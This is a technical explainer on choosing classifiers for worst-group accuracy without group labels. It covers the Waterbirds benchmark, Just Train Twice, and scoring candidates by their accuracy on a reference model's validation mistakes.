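# Choosing a model for worst-group accuracy without group labels: accuracy on misclassified validation examples and its harmonic mean with average accuracy

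## The choice to be made, and why average accuracy makes it badly

Model selection in machine learning means choosing which of several trained versions of a classifier to keep. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" or "landbird" for a photograph, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Developers usually set aside some examples with known classes, run every version on them, and keep the version with the most right answers. This works well if only the total matters, but the chosen version can still make most of its mistakes on one small part of the data, and developers can miss this if nobody has recorded which examples belong to that part.

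### Waterbirds

Much of the research on this problem uses a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The background is therefore a spurious attribute, meaning that it correlates with the class in the training data but doesn't define it, since a gull pasted onto a forest is still a waterbird.

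Class and background split the images into four groups. A group label identifies an image's group, while a class label gives only the kind of bird. The groups where bird and background don't match are small and are called the minority groups. The counts below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), whose table swaps the bird and background names. The accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

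| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy of an ERM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the ordinary way to train a model. It adjusts the model to minimize its average loss on the training examples, where the loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are.

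Write $p_g$ for the share of group $g$ in the data and $A_g(f)$ for the fraction of that group that model $f$ classifies correctly. Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy (WGA) are then

$$A(f) = \sum_g p_g\,A_g(f), \qquad \mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_g A_g(f).$$

With the figures in the table the sum comes to 97.3% and the minimum is 72.6%.

By convention, the weights in that sum are the training shares. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) lists 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images in the standard splits. Sagawa and colleagues included equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class of the validation and test sets, because the training proportions would have left too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. When they report an average, they weight the group accuracies by the training shares. Without this weighting, the same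 ERM model's accuracy on the balanced test set would be about 86%, if the two classes occur there as often as in training. A validation set split off from an ordinary training set does not have balanced backgrounds.

The gap between 97.3% and 72.6% arises because the network relies on the background. Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, tested this on waterbirds photographed on water, using a smaller network trained by ERM. Pasting the same birds onto other water scenes gave an accuracy of 93.2%, averaged over five training runs, while pasting them onto land scenes gave 40.6%.

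The developer can see this problem only on examples the network wasn't trained on. With default settings, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but reached only 60.0% accuracy on its worst group in the test set.

### Candidates and oracle selection

Developers rarely train just one model. The result of training depends on a random seed and on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen beforehand, such as the learning rate (how large a step training takes at each update), the strength of regularization (which limits how closely the model fits the training data), and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. One run can also yield many models, since the developer can save a copy, called a checkpoint, after every epoch. All of these models are candidates, including those trained with different methods. Idrissi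 and colleagues, for example, drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method on each dataset, trained each combination five times, and used runs of 360 epochs on Waterbirds.

The developer compares candidates on the validation set, which is held-out data, and uses the test set only to measure the chosen model. If the validation examples have group labels, the developer can compute every candidate's WGA and keep the candidate with the highest. This is called oracle selection, and any criterion that doesn't use the labels is judged against it.

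Oracle selection is also common in research on methods that supposedly need no group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods that use group labels in training with methods that do not, and picks every method's checkpoint by WGA to treat them alike. This is a fair way to compare methods, but the published figures depend on a selection method that a developer without group labels could not use.

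### Just Train Twice

The method in Liu and colleagues' title, Just Train Twice (JTT), is a good example of how the labels come back in. It has two steps:

1. Train a first model by ERM for $T$ epochs, and list the training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a second model by ERM on a dataset in which each listed example appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.

If $E$ is the list and $\ell$ the loss, the second model minimizes

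$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y).$$

The idea is that a briefly trained model classifies most images correctly from their backgrounds, so its mistakes come disproportionately from the minority groups. Repeating those images should make the second model rely more on the bird.

No step uses a group label, but someone has to choose $T$ and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, along with the learning rate and the regularization. If $T$ is too large, the first model fits the whole training set and the list is empty. Liu and colleagues varied $T$ from 20 to 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that WGA was high between 40 and 60 and dropped on either side. If $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ is 1, JTT is the same as ERM. They chose 60 epochs and a factor of 100 by computing WGA on a validation set with group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*,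 makes the same complaint about methods that rely on signals from early training, which have to stop at the right epoch. Developers typically find that epoch with group-labelled validation data.

### The arithmetic of the average

A developer who tunes for average accuracy can pass over a model that does much better on the minority groups. If a candidate matches the ERM model in the table but also classifies every waterbird on land correctly, that group's accuracy rises by 27.4 points and the average rises by only 0.32. A loss of 0.44 points on landbirds on land cancels the gain. Even perfect accuracy on both minority groups would raise the average by only 1.3 points, and a loss of about 1.4 points across the majority groups would cancel that. A loss of that size is not surprising, since a model that stops using the background gives up a cue that is right 95% of the time.

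A high average does not guarantee much either. If the smallest group has share $p$ and the average accuracy is $A$, all the errors could lie in that group, so the most that follows is

$$\mathrm{WGA} \ge \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1-A}{p}\right).$$

For Waterbirds, with $p$ at 1.17%, this bound stays at zero until average accuracy passes 98.8%, and at 99% it is only 14%. In practice, WGA does vary widely among models with high average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM networks under three regularization regimes and got average test accuracies between 93.8% and 97.3%, with WGA from 6.7% to 60.0%. They also trained a network by group DRO, which uses group labels to minimize the loss of the worst group, and it had an average accuracy of 96.6% and a WGA of 84.6%. Choosing by average accuracy would have selected the 97.3% model over this one, gaining 0.7 points of average accuracy and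 losing almost 25 points of WGA.

The calculation assumes that the validation set has the same imbalance as the training set, which is what a random split produces. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) make this central to their explanation, since a model that exploits the background during training can exploit it just as well on the validation set. They add that networks tend to learn the simple cue early and have to unlearn it later. In a run on Waterbirds, they found a stretch of epochs in which accuracy rose on the minority groups but fell on the majority groups, and average accuracy also fell for a while. A developer who ends training once validation accuracy stops improving may do so during this stretch.

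### What the wrong criterion costs

Liu and colleagues' main comparison covers five methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. On all four, the ERM model had the highest average test accuracy but the lowest WGA, so ranking the finished models by average accuracy would have put the model with the lowest WGA first.

To isolate the effect of the selection criterion, they also took three methods that train without group labels, tuned each on the validation set once for average accuracy and once for WGA, and measured WGA on the test set. CVaR DRO concentrates training on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network beside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased network. The second dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity portraits. The class is blond or not blond hair, the spurious attribute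 is gender, and blond men make up under 1% of the training images.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for WGA | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The losses run from 14 to 53 points. Every figure in the two "average" columns is also lower than the WGA of plain ERM tuned for WGA, which was 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The CelebA columns give cleaner evidence for the imbalance explanation, because nobody could balance that validation set by pasting in new backgrounds. Liu and colleagues noticed that selecting on average accuracy favoured weaker regularization and longer training, both of which let a reweighted model drift back towards ordinary ERM behaviour.

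Idrissi and colleagues found the same thing in a larger search over seven methods and four datasets. Selecting by average accuracy instead of WGA lowered test WGA by between 10.4 and 24.4 points, averaged over the datasets. ERM lost 15.6 points and JTT lost 19.7. Group DRO lost 14.9, even though it had group labels for every training example. Under oracle selection, the best and worst of the seven methods were only 10.9 points apart, so most of them lost more from the change of criterion than the full gap between methods. Subtracting the losses from the oracle scores shows that no method selected by average accuracy got above 68.4%, while ERM with oracle selection averaged 73.5%. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group information matters much more for model selection than for training.

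Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned this loss into a ratio, the Price of Unawareness. For a method with a set $\Gamma$ of hyperparameter settings,

$$\mathrm{PoU} = \frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma} \mathrm{WGA}_{\text{test}}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}_{\text{test}}(\gamma_{\text{avg}})},$$

where $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ is the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A value of 1 means that the average led to the best setting available. The numerator takes the best result on the test set itself, so it is slightly more generous than oracle selection on a validation set. For Waterbirds they weighted validation accuracy back to the training shares, precisely so that the balanced backgrounds would not leak group information into the choice. The table gives means over three seeds. MaskTune is a method that hides the image regions an ERM model relies on and then trains it a little further;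 Even-Odd and cMNIST are sets of handwritten digits in which colour is the spurious attribute.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Even-Odd | cMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| JTT | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| LfF | 1.32 | 1.68 | 5.26 | 1.29 |
| MaskTune | 1.53 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

Selecting by average accuracy can lose little WGA and still give a poor model. ERM lost almost none on Waterbirds because none of its settings did well; the selected one had a WGA of 44.9%. JTT had settings that reached about 60%, but average accuracy led to one at 44.5%, no better than ERM despite the second round of training. The ratio of 5.26 for LfF is unstable because its denominator, the selected model's WGA, was about 3%.

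LfF has a setting $q$ that controls how biased the first network is, and the bias amplification disappears as $q$ approaches zero. In the same experiments, selecting by average accuracy on Waterbirds gave $q = 0.05$, the smallest value available, while the best value was 0.75. Average accuracy is also an unreliable criterion because it can do worse than a random pick. On Waterbirds, choosing settings at random would have given an expected WGA of 49.6% for JTT and 46.8% for MaskTune, compared with 44.5% and 35.7% when choosing by average accuracy. On cMNIST, average accuracy beat a random pick for both methods.

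### When the validation set is balanced

The evidence is mixed on whether a better-balanced validation set would solve the problem. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes POTER, a method that weights training examples using a reference set. One variant, tested on Waterbirds, used the whole validation set with only class labels as the reference and selected the model by mean validation accuracy. It reached a WGA of 89.3%, against 90.9% for the standard version with group labels. The paper links this result to a validation set that represents the test distribution. On Waterbirds, that means the backgrounds are balanced by design, which is a form of group information even if no image has a group label.

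Mansouri's results on the same dataset go the other way. Fisher-Glass training adds a penalty of adjustable strength to ERM, meant to strengthen the information about the class that remains after allowing for a nuisance such as the background. Mansouri trained linear classifiers on fixed image features at five penalty strengths, including zero, which is plain ERM. To choose among them without group labels, Mansouri kept the candidates whose average validation loss was within one standard error of the lowest, then took the one with the best information score. In all five seeds, this selected the same model as minimizing average validation loss. Compared with plain ERM, average test accuracy rose by about two points, to 77.5%, but WGA fell by 12.6 points, from 55.7% to 43.1%.

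Group labels would hardly have helped at the last step. Choosing by validation WGA among the same low-loss candidates gave 44.2%, which suggests that the loss requirement had already removed the better models. Mansouri designed this analysis after seeing earlier test results, and the 95% interval for the drop in WGA runs from 3.7 to 21.6 points, so its size is quite uncertain. The average here covered the standard validation images, where waterbirds on land are roughly one in nine instead of one in eighty-five. Even in an average over a balanced set, gains on the larger groups can offset losses on the smallest.

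### The task without group labels

One approach is to remove the settings that need tuning. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a method with no hyperparameters beyond those of ordinary training, so its Price of Unawareness is 1 by construction. Kumar finds minority examples by perturbing the inputs of a fully trained model, which leaves no epoch to choose, and raises WGA on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Such methods reduce the number of candidate models, but the developer must still choose among these methods and plain ERM.

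So the developer has to rank candidates by WGA without being able to compute it. The developer has the validation inputs, their class labels and each candidate's predictions, but doesn't know which group each example belongs to, and therefore doesn't know the shares $p_g$ or the accuracies $A_g(f)$. A substitute score only needs to put the candidates in the right order, mainly near the top. If it were twenty points too high for every candidate, it would still lead to the same choice as oracle selection. The most direct proposal starts, like JTT, with the examples that an ordinary ERM model gets wrong, and measures how many of them each candidate gets right.

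## Building the error set from a reference model's mistakes

Collecting these mistakes takes one extra model and one pass over the validation data. The developer

1. trains a classifier by ERM on the training set (this is the reference model, written $r$ below);
2. freezes it, so that its predictions stay the same from then on;
3. runs it once on the validation set $V$, which shares no examples with its training data;
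4. keeps the validation examples that it misclassifies.

The examples kept in the last step form the error set:

$$E=\{(x,y)\in V : r(x)\neq y\}.$$

Liu and colleagues' method, JTT, collects mistakes on the training data, where a fully trained network may make none. Using validation examples mostly removes that risk, because even a network that fits every training image usually misclassifies some new ones.

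Freezing the reference model keeps the candidates comparable. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds its set of hard validation examples in every round of training, using the examples on which the current classifier has the highest loss. This suits a training method because the classifier's weaknesses change as it trains. In model selection, it would mean scoring each candidate on a different set, so a high score could come from an easy set rather than a good candidate.

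Storing the class that the reference model predicted also requires no extra computation. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) sorts validation examples by their true class and by the prediction of a deliberately biased classifier. With two classes, this gives four cells, two of which contain the mistakes, so the pass that produces the error set also splits it by class.

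### The enrichment formula

Like the list that JTT builds, the error set should contain a far higher proportion of minority examples than the data as a whole. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) derive how much higher this proportion is in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*.

Suppose there are two classes and an attribute with two values, such as bird type and background. Let $y$ be an example's class and $a$ the class that its attribute usually goes with, so that $a=y$ for a landbird on land and $a\neq y$ for a landbird on water. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples with $a=y$. Assume the reference model predicts $a$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the other class with probability $\varepsilon$ in every group.

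On a majority example, following the attribute gives the right answer, so the reference errs with probability $\varepsilon$. On a minority example, following the attribute gives the wrong answer, so the reference errs with probability $1-\varepsilon$. A randomly drawn example is then a majority mistake with probability $\varepsilon\rho$ and a minority mistake with probability $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)$. Dividing the minority mistakes by all mistakes gives

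$$P(a\neq y \mid r(x)\neq y)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues use $\rho=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. Out of 1,000 examples, 950 follow the usual link and 50 don't. The reference misclassifies 19 of the 950 and 49 of the 50, so minority examples make up 49 of 68 mistakes, or 72%. That is about 14 times their share of the data. The enrichment fades as $\varepsilon$ grows:

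| $\varepsilon$ | Mistakes per 1,000 examples | Minority mistakes | Minority share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 68 | 49 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 95 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 0.20 | 230 | 40 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 25 | 5% |

The minority share falls mainly because majority examples enter the set. As $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 0.20, the set loses only 10 minority examples but gains 190 majority ones. The minority share falls to one half when $\varepsilon=1-\rho$, so a rarer minority needs a more consistent reference model. If only 0.5% of examples break the link, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 gives a minority share of 20%.

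A real reference can have error rates that don't sum to one across the two kinds of group. Writing $e_{\text{min}}$ and $e_{\text{maj}}$ for its error rates on minority and majority examples, and $\pi$ for the minority share of the error set, the same argument gives

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{e_{\text{min}}}{e_{\text{maj}}}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

A reference model's usefulness depends on the ratio of its error rates on minority and majority examples. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues gets about 27% of minority examples wrong, far below the 98% in the worked example, but it gets only 1.4% of majority examples wrong. With the training proportions of Waterbirds, about half of its mistakes would come from minority groups, ten times their share of the training data. So an ordinary, fairly accurate ERM model can be a useful reference.

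The standard Waterbirds validation set would make this method look better than it is, because half of its examples are minority examples. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. If the model's test error rates held on this set, it would make about 169 mistakes, 95% of them on minority examples. On a validation set of the same size with the training proportions, it would make about 32 mistakes, of which 16 would be on minority examples and only about four on waterbirds on land.

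### Where the assumption fails

Garg and colleagues call their assumption simplicity bias, after the tendency of neural networks to learn simple, prominent features before complex ones. They assume that the reference agrees with the attribute on a share $1-\varepsilon$ of all examples, but their proof requires a stronger condition because it uses the same $\varepsilon$ inside the majority and the minority groups. For example, with $\rho=0.95$, a perfect classifier agrees with the attribute on 95% of examples, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the formula gives a minority share of one half among its mistakes, even though it makes none. The reference therefore has to follow the attribute on the minority examples too, and a developer without group labels can't check that directly.

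The fit varies across their own experiments. They train the first model for only one to three epochs, since it only has to find hard examples. On a five-class set of coloured digits, where colour matches class in 99.5% of training images but is unrelated to it in the test set, this model had an average test accuracy of 20.7% and a WGA of zero. A model that followed colour alone would get 20%, so the assumption holds almost exactly there. On Waterbirds the model's WGA was 18.6% and on CelebA 23.7%, whereas an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 implies about 2%. If the Waterbirds model also departed from the background on 18.6% of majority examples, the minority share of the error set would be 19% instead of 72%.

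The clearest failure is on UMNIST, where the task is to separate handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The rare group is the digit 8, cut down to 234 training images, or 0.5% of the total. Plain ERM reaches a WGA of 93.9%, so a reference model classifies many of the 8s correctly, and those never enter the error set. For example, if a reference model misclassified 6% of a group this rare and 1% of everything else, only 3% of its error set would come from the group. The rest would be digits that are hard to read for other reasons.

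The effect also appears in a related score from Garg and colleagues. Their method sends examples that the first model misclassifies to a "hard" branch of a tree of classifiers, and uses the lowest validation accuracy across branches as a stand-in for WGA. The rank correlation between this score and true WGA during training was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.92 on CelebA and 0.90 on the coloured digits, but only 0.43 on UMNIST, where the final model still had a WGA of 93.7%. The weak correlation matters less in such a case, because there is less to gain from choosing well when the reference model already does well on the minority groups. But the developer can't distinguish this case from one where the error set missed a group that the candidates handle badly.

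### Training the reference

The reference ought to depend on the spurious attribute more than any model one would deploy. Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021), in *Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations*, proposed a procedure that reaches this without group labels at any stage. A poster by the same three researchers, *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, gives the recipe for the reference model:

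- Stop training after one epoch.
- Choose the remaining hyperparameters for the highest average validation accuracy.

Early stopping regularizes strongly because the network has little time to learn more than the easiest cues. The second rule exploits the weakness that makes average accuracy a poor criterion for the final model, so it should work less well on a balanced validation set. A model that used only the background would score 95% on data with the training proportions of Waterbirds but only about 50% on the standard validation set, where tuning for average accuracy would favour a reference model that uses the bird itself.

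Bardenhagen and colleagues checked the resulting sets with true group labels. Precision is the share of the error set that comes from minority groups, and recall is the share of all minority examples that end up in the error set. They compared their recipe with JTT, whose first model is tuned using group labels, on the training sets of Waterbirds, CelebA and Poverty. Access to group labels could raise recall, but precision stayed similar. This is fairly good news for model selection, because low precision is worse than low recall. Low recall makes the error set smaller and its accuracy figures noisier, and it may leave out the easier minority examples. With low precision, the score partly measures performance on majority examples.

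How much early stopping helps depends on whether the mistakes come from training or validation data. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, collected mistakes on the Waterbirds training set, as JTT does, and gave them extra weight while training continued. When the first stage was plain ERM, the final WGA fell from 82.2% with 80 epochs of that stage to 75.2% with 100 and 68.9% with 120. This is probably because the network gradually memorizes the minority images, as in JTT, so they drop out of the error set. Memorizing training images doesn't remove validation images from an error set, so a reference model used for selection should be less sensitive to the number of epochs, though these results don't cover that case.

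Early stopping can even make the reference less biased. LaBonte and colleagues tracked group accuracies during ERM training on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic, where the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a gender. WGA fell as training went on, so a reference stopped early on this dataset would depend less on the attribute than a fully trained one, which is the opposite of what early stopping is meant to achieve.

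### Amplifying the bias

Instead of relying on the right stopping point, one can change how the reference trains. Li and colleagues give every training example $i$ its own adjustable vector $b_i$, and add it to the network's output before computing the loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\big).$$

Training adjusts the network and the vectors together. The network soon classifies an easy example correctly by itself. For a hard example, changing $b_i$ lowers the loss faster than changing the network does, so the network learns little from it. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect. Li and colleagues drop the vectors before collecting mistakes, and validation examples never have one, so a network trained this way can serve as a reference model unchanged. With $\lambda=70$, the final WGA on Waterbirds was 88.8%, 88.8% and 88.5% after first stages of 80, 100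 and 120 epochs, so nearly all of the decline seen with plain ERM disappeared.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, amplify the bias by removing information about the class. They work with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that represents both as vectors in the same space. They compute the vectors of short texts that name each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and stack them as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The projection

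$$\Pi = I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes from an image's vector everything that lies along those text vectors. They then train a linear classifier on what is left. Since the most direct evidence about the bird is gone, the classifier puts more weight on the background. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression: the weight on the spurious feature goes up if that feature is positively correlated with the contribution of the removed part, after accounting for the features that remain.

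They report precision and recall for the worst group alone, measured on the Waterbirds training set with CLIP features. One of the methods compared, CA, uses the mistakes CLIP makes when it classifies images without further training.

| Source of the mistakes | Worst-group recall | Worst-group precision |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training (CA) | 46.4% | 15.6% |
| ERM model (JTT) | 78.6% | 24.1% |
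| Classifier with class information removed | 80.4% | 44.3% |

The recall figures correspond to 26, 44 and 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Dividing these counts by precision gives approximate set sizes of 167, 183 and 102 images. Compared with JTT, removing class information found just one more waterbird on land but excluded about 80 other images. Some of those may have been landbirds on water, which are also minority examples but count against precision here. Even JTT's precision of 24.1% is about 20 times the group's 1.2% share of the training set.

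These figures are for training images, which the classifiers in the second and third rows had already seen with their labels. When a reference model is used for model selection, it classifies new images, so the number of mistakes and their mix of groups could differ. The ranking of the three methods is probably a better guide than the percentages.

### One reference or several

A single training run has quirks. Change the random seed, and some validation examples near the boundary between classes enter or leave the error set. Bardenhagen and colleagues therefore train $K$ references and average the score that each candidate gets on the $K$ resulting sets. If the score is accuracy on the error set, averaging is the same as giving validation example $i$ the weight

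$$w_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathbf{1}[i\in E_k]}{|E_k|},$$

where $E_k$ is the error set of reference $k$ and the indicator is 1 if the example belongs to it. With four sets of equal size, an example that all four references misclassify counts four times as much as an example that only one of them misclassifies.

In a comparison of one, two and four references on Waterbirds, CelebA, the Adult dataset and two sets of altered digits, using more references made the score more reliable for choosing when to stop training the final model. This fits the reasoning behind the error set, since every reference learns the same shortcut from the same data, while seed-dependent mistakes should mostly differ between runs. Averaging over references doesn't remove mistakes they all share for another reason, such as a wrong class label. It takes little extra compute if each reference trains for one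 epoch, but much more if the references are fully trained.

### Highest loss instead of wrong predictions

An alternative is to rank validation examples by the reference model's loss and keep those with the highest loss. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) samples examples by the loss of an ERM model, and Yazdan Parast and colleagues take a fixed number of the highest-loss examples from each class. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the model is wrong exactly when its loss exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the error set already consists of the examples above a loss threshold, and ranking only changes that threshold.

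Lowering the threshold makes the error set larger, which helps if the reference model makes few mistakes, but the added examples are ones the model classified correctly. Raising it keeps only the most extreme mistakes. Taking a fixed number of examples per class guarantees that each class appears, but many of the examples chosen from a class with few mistakes will be easy.

LaBonte and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what such sets contain. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), adjusts the last layer of an ERM network using a small number of held-out examples. They tried four ways of picking these examples. Two pick the examples with the highest loss, under either the fully trained network or an early checkpoint. The other two pick the examples on which the fully trained network disagrees most with an early checkpoint, or with itself under dropout, which randomly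 switches off units in the last layer. The table gives the share of picked examples that came from the worst group or groups. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words are the spurious attribute.

| Way of picking | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All held-out data | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
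| Highest loss, full training | 45% | 25% | 51% | 4% |
| Highest loss, early checkpoint | 45% | 7% | 37% | 20% |
| Disagreement, dropout | 55% | 13% | 13% | 3% |
| Disagreement, early checkpoint | 67% | 2% | 24% | 4% |

Selecting high-loss examples strongly enriches the set for minority examples on CelebA and CivilComments. The early checkpoint did worse than the full network on both datasets but much better on MultiNLI, so no single stopping rule suits all three. The Waterbirds results are harder to interpret. The held-out data were already balanced by background, and high loss selected slightly fewer minority examples than random selection did, although the error rates of Liu and colleagues' model suggest that plain mistakes should be overwhelmingly minority examples. SELF's sets differ from a plain error set, though, because they contain 20, 100 or 500 examples regardless of how many mistakes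 there are, and because LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to tune both that size and the stopping point.

A set with more worst-group examples was not always better for SELF. On CivilComments, SELF reached a WGA of 62.7% with the full network's highest-loss examples, 79.1% with examples on which that network disagreed with an early checkpoint, and 80.5% with random examples. After training on the highest-loss examples, the adjusted network classified only 0.4% of them correctly on CivilComments and 0.2% on MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that such examples are too difficult to learn without changing the network's features, and suggest that high loss selects the hardest or noisiest points.

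Model selection evaluates candidates on the error set without training them on it, so this failure doesn't carry over directly. But examples that every candidate gets wrong can't help rank them, which is a reason to keep all of the reference model's mistakes, not just those with the highest loss.

### Disagreement between two models

Disagreement has a theoretical argument of its own. LaBonte and colleagues consider two models that share the same features and differ only in how their last layers weight them. Let $c$ be the signal from the feature that defines the class and $s$ the signal from the spurious one, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha+\beta$ is the same in both models and all other weights are equal, then the models' outputs on an example differ by

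$$|\beta_1-\beta_2|\cdot|c-s|.$$

On a majority example, $c$ and $s$ have the same sign and partly cancel. On a minority example they have opposite signs, so the difference is the gap in weights multiplied by $|c|+|s|$. For signals of equal size, disagreement is therefore always greater on the minority example. This holds whichever model depends more on the spurious attribute, which helps on a dataset like CivilComments, where the early checkpoint is the less biased one. But the two models must depend on the attribute to different degrees, because if both use the background equally, then $\beta_1=\beta_2$ and the disagreement is zero for every example.

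This may be part of why disagreement with an early checkpoint found so few blond men in CelebA, 2% against 25% for high loss. The set also leaves out examples that both models misclassify with similar confidence. If there are two classes and we compare only the predicted classes, two models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the disagreement set leaves out every mistake they share. Averaging over several references instead gives shared mistakes the most weight.

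Mistakes are the more natural starting point for a developer who already has class labels for the whole validation set. Disagreement is more attractive when even class labels are scarce, because the developer can compute it from predictions alone. LaBonte and colleagues needed labels only for the examples they picked, less than 3% of the held-out data.

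## Scoring candidates on the error set

With the error set $E$ in hand, the developer runs each candidate $f$ on it and counts the right answers. Error-set accuracy is

$$P(f)=\frac{|\{(x,y)\in E : f(x)=y\}|}{|E|}.$$

In a hypothetical validation set of 10,000 examples in two classes, the reference model misclassifies 600, so its average accuracy is 94%. A candidate that classifies 240 of those 600 correctly has a $P$ of 40%. The other 9,400 examples don't affect $P$, so $P$ can't be the only criterion.

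$P$ is usually well below WGA, because it covers only examples that have already defeated one model. For a group $g$, let $e_g$ be the fraction that the reference misclassifies, $P_g(f)$ the candidate's accuracy on that fraction, and $R_g(f)$ its accuracy on the rest of the group. Then

$$A_g(f)=e_g\,P_g(f)+(1-e_g)\,R_g(f).$$

Liu and colleagues' ERM model misclassifies 27.4% of the waterbirds on land. A candidate that corrects half of those mistakes and adds no new ones has 86.3% accuracy on the group. If it corrects 70% of them instead, its accuracy is 91.8%. The 20-point gap on the misclassified examples shrinks to 5.5 points on the whole group, but the order of the candidates stays the same. The order can change if a candidate misclassifies group members that the reference model got right. Since $E$ usually pools mistakes from several groups, $P$ follows WGA only if the worst group's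 accuracy moves with accuracy on the pooled mistakes.

The ranking also depends on scoring every candidate on the same 600 examples. Suppose a weaker reference model misclassifies those 600 and another 600 that are easier, and the candidate with 40% gets 540 of the easier ones right. Its score rises to 780 of 1,200, or 65%, only because the error set changed, and it now appears better than a rival that scored 50% on the original set.

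### The reference always scores zero

The reference gets every example in $E$ wrong by construction, so its $P$ is zero whatever its WGA. Any candidate that corrects even one of the 600 mistakes ranks above it, so a developer who selects by $P$ alone can never keep the reference, even if it is the best model available.

This can happen in practice. In Garg and colleagues' comparison on UMNIST, the digit dataset with few 8s, plain ERM had a WGA of 93.9% and an average accuracy of 98.7%. JTT had 92.2% and 98.5%, and Correct-n-Contrast, which trains the network to give similar features to examples of the same class from different inferred groups, had 92.8% and 97.3%. If that ERM model were the reference, it would be certain to rank last under $P$, behind two methods that did worse on both measures. ERM's lead in WGA is uncertain, though, because the gaps are about as large as the variation between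 seeds.

The simplest fix is to exclude the reference model from the ranking and use ERM models trained with other seeds to represent ordinary training, but those models' scores also have a problem.

### A retrained copy scores above zero

Suppose the developer trains the same network again on the same data, changing only the random seed. The copy is no more robust than the reference, but it makes somewhat different mistakes. Let $r_i$ be the probability that such a training run produces a model that misclassifies example $i$, and assume that two runs err independently on each example given $r_i$. Example $i$ enters the error set with probability $r_i$, and the copy then gets it right with probability $1-r_i$. Dividing the expected number of corrected mistakes by the expected size of the error set gives

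$$\frac{\sum_i r_i(1-r_i)}{\sum_i r_i}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{\mathbb{E}[r]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean over all validation examples. Strictly, this is a ratio of two expectations, but with hundreds of mistakes it is very close to the copy's expected accuracy.

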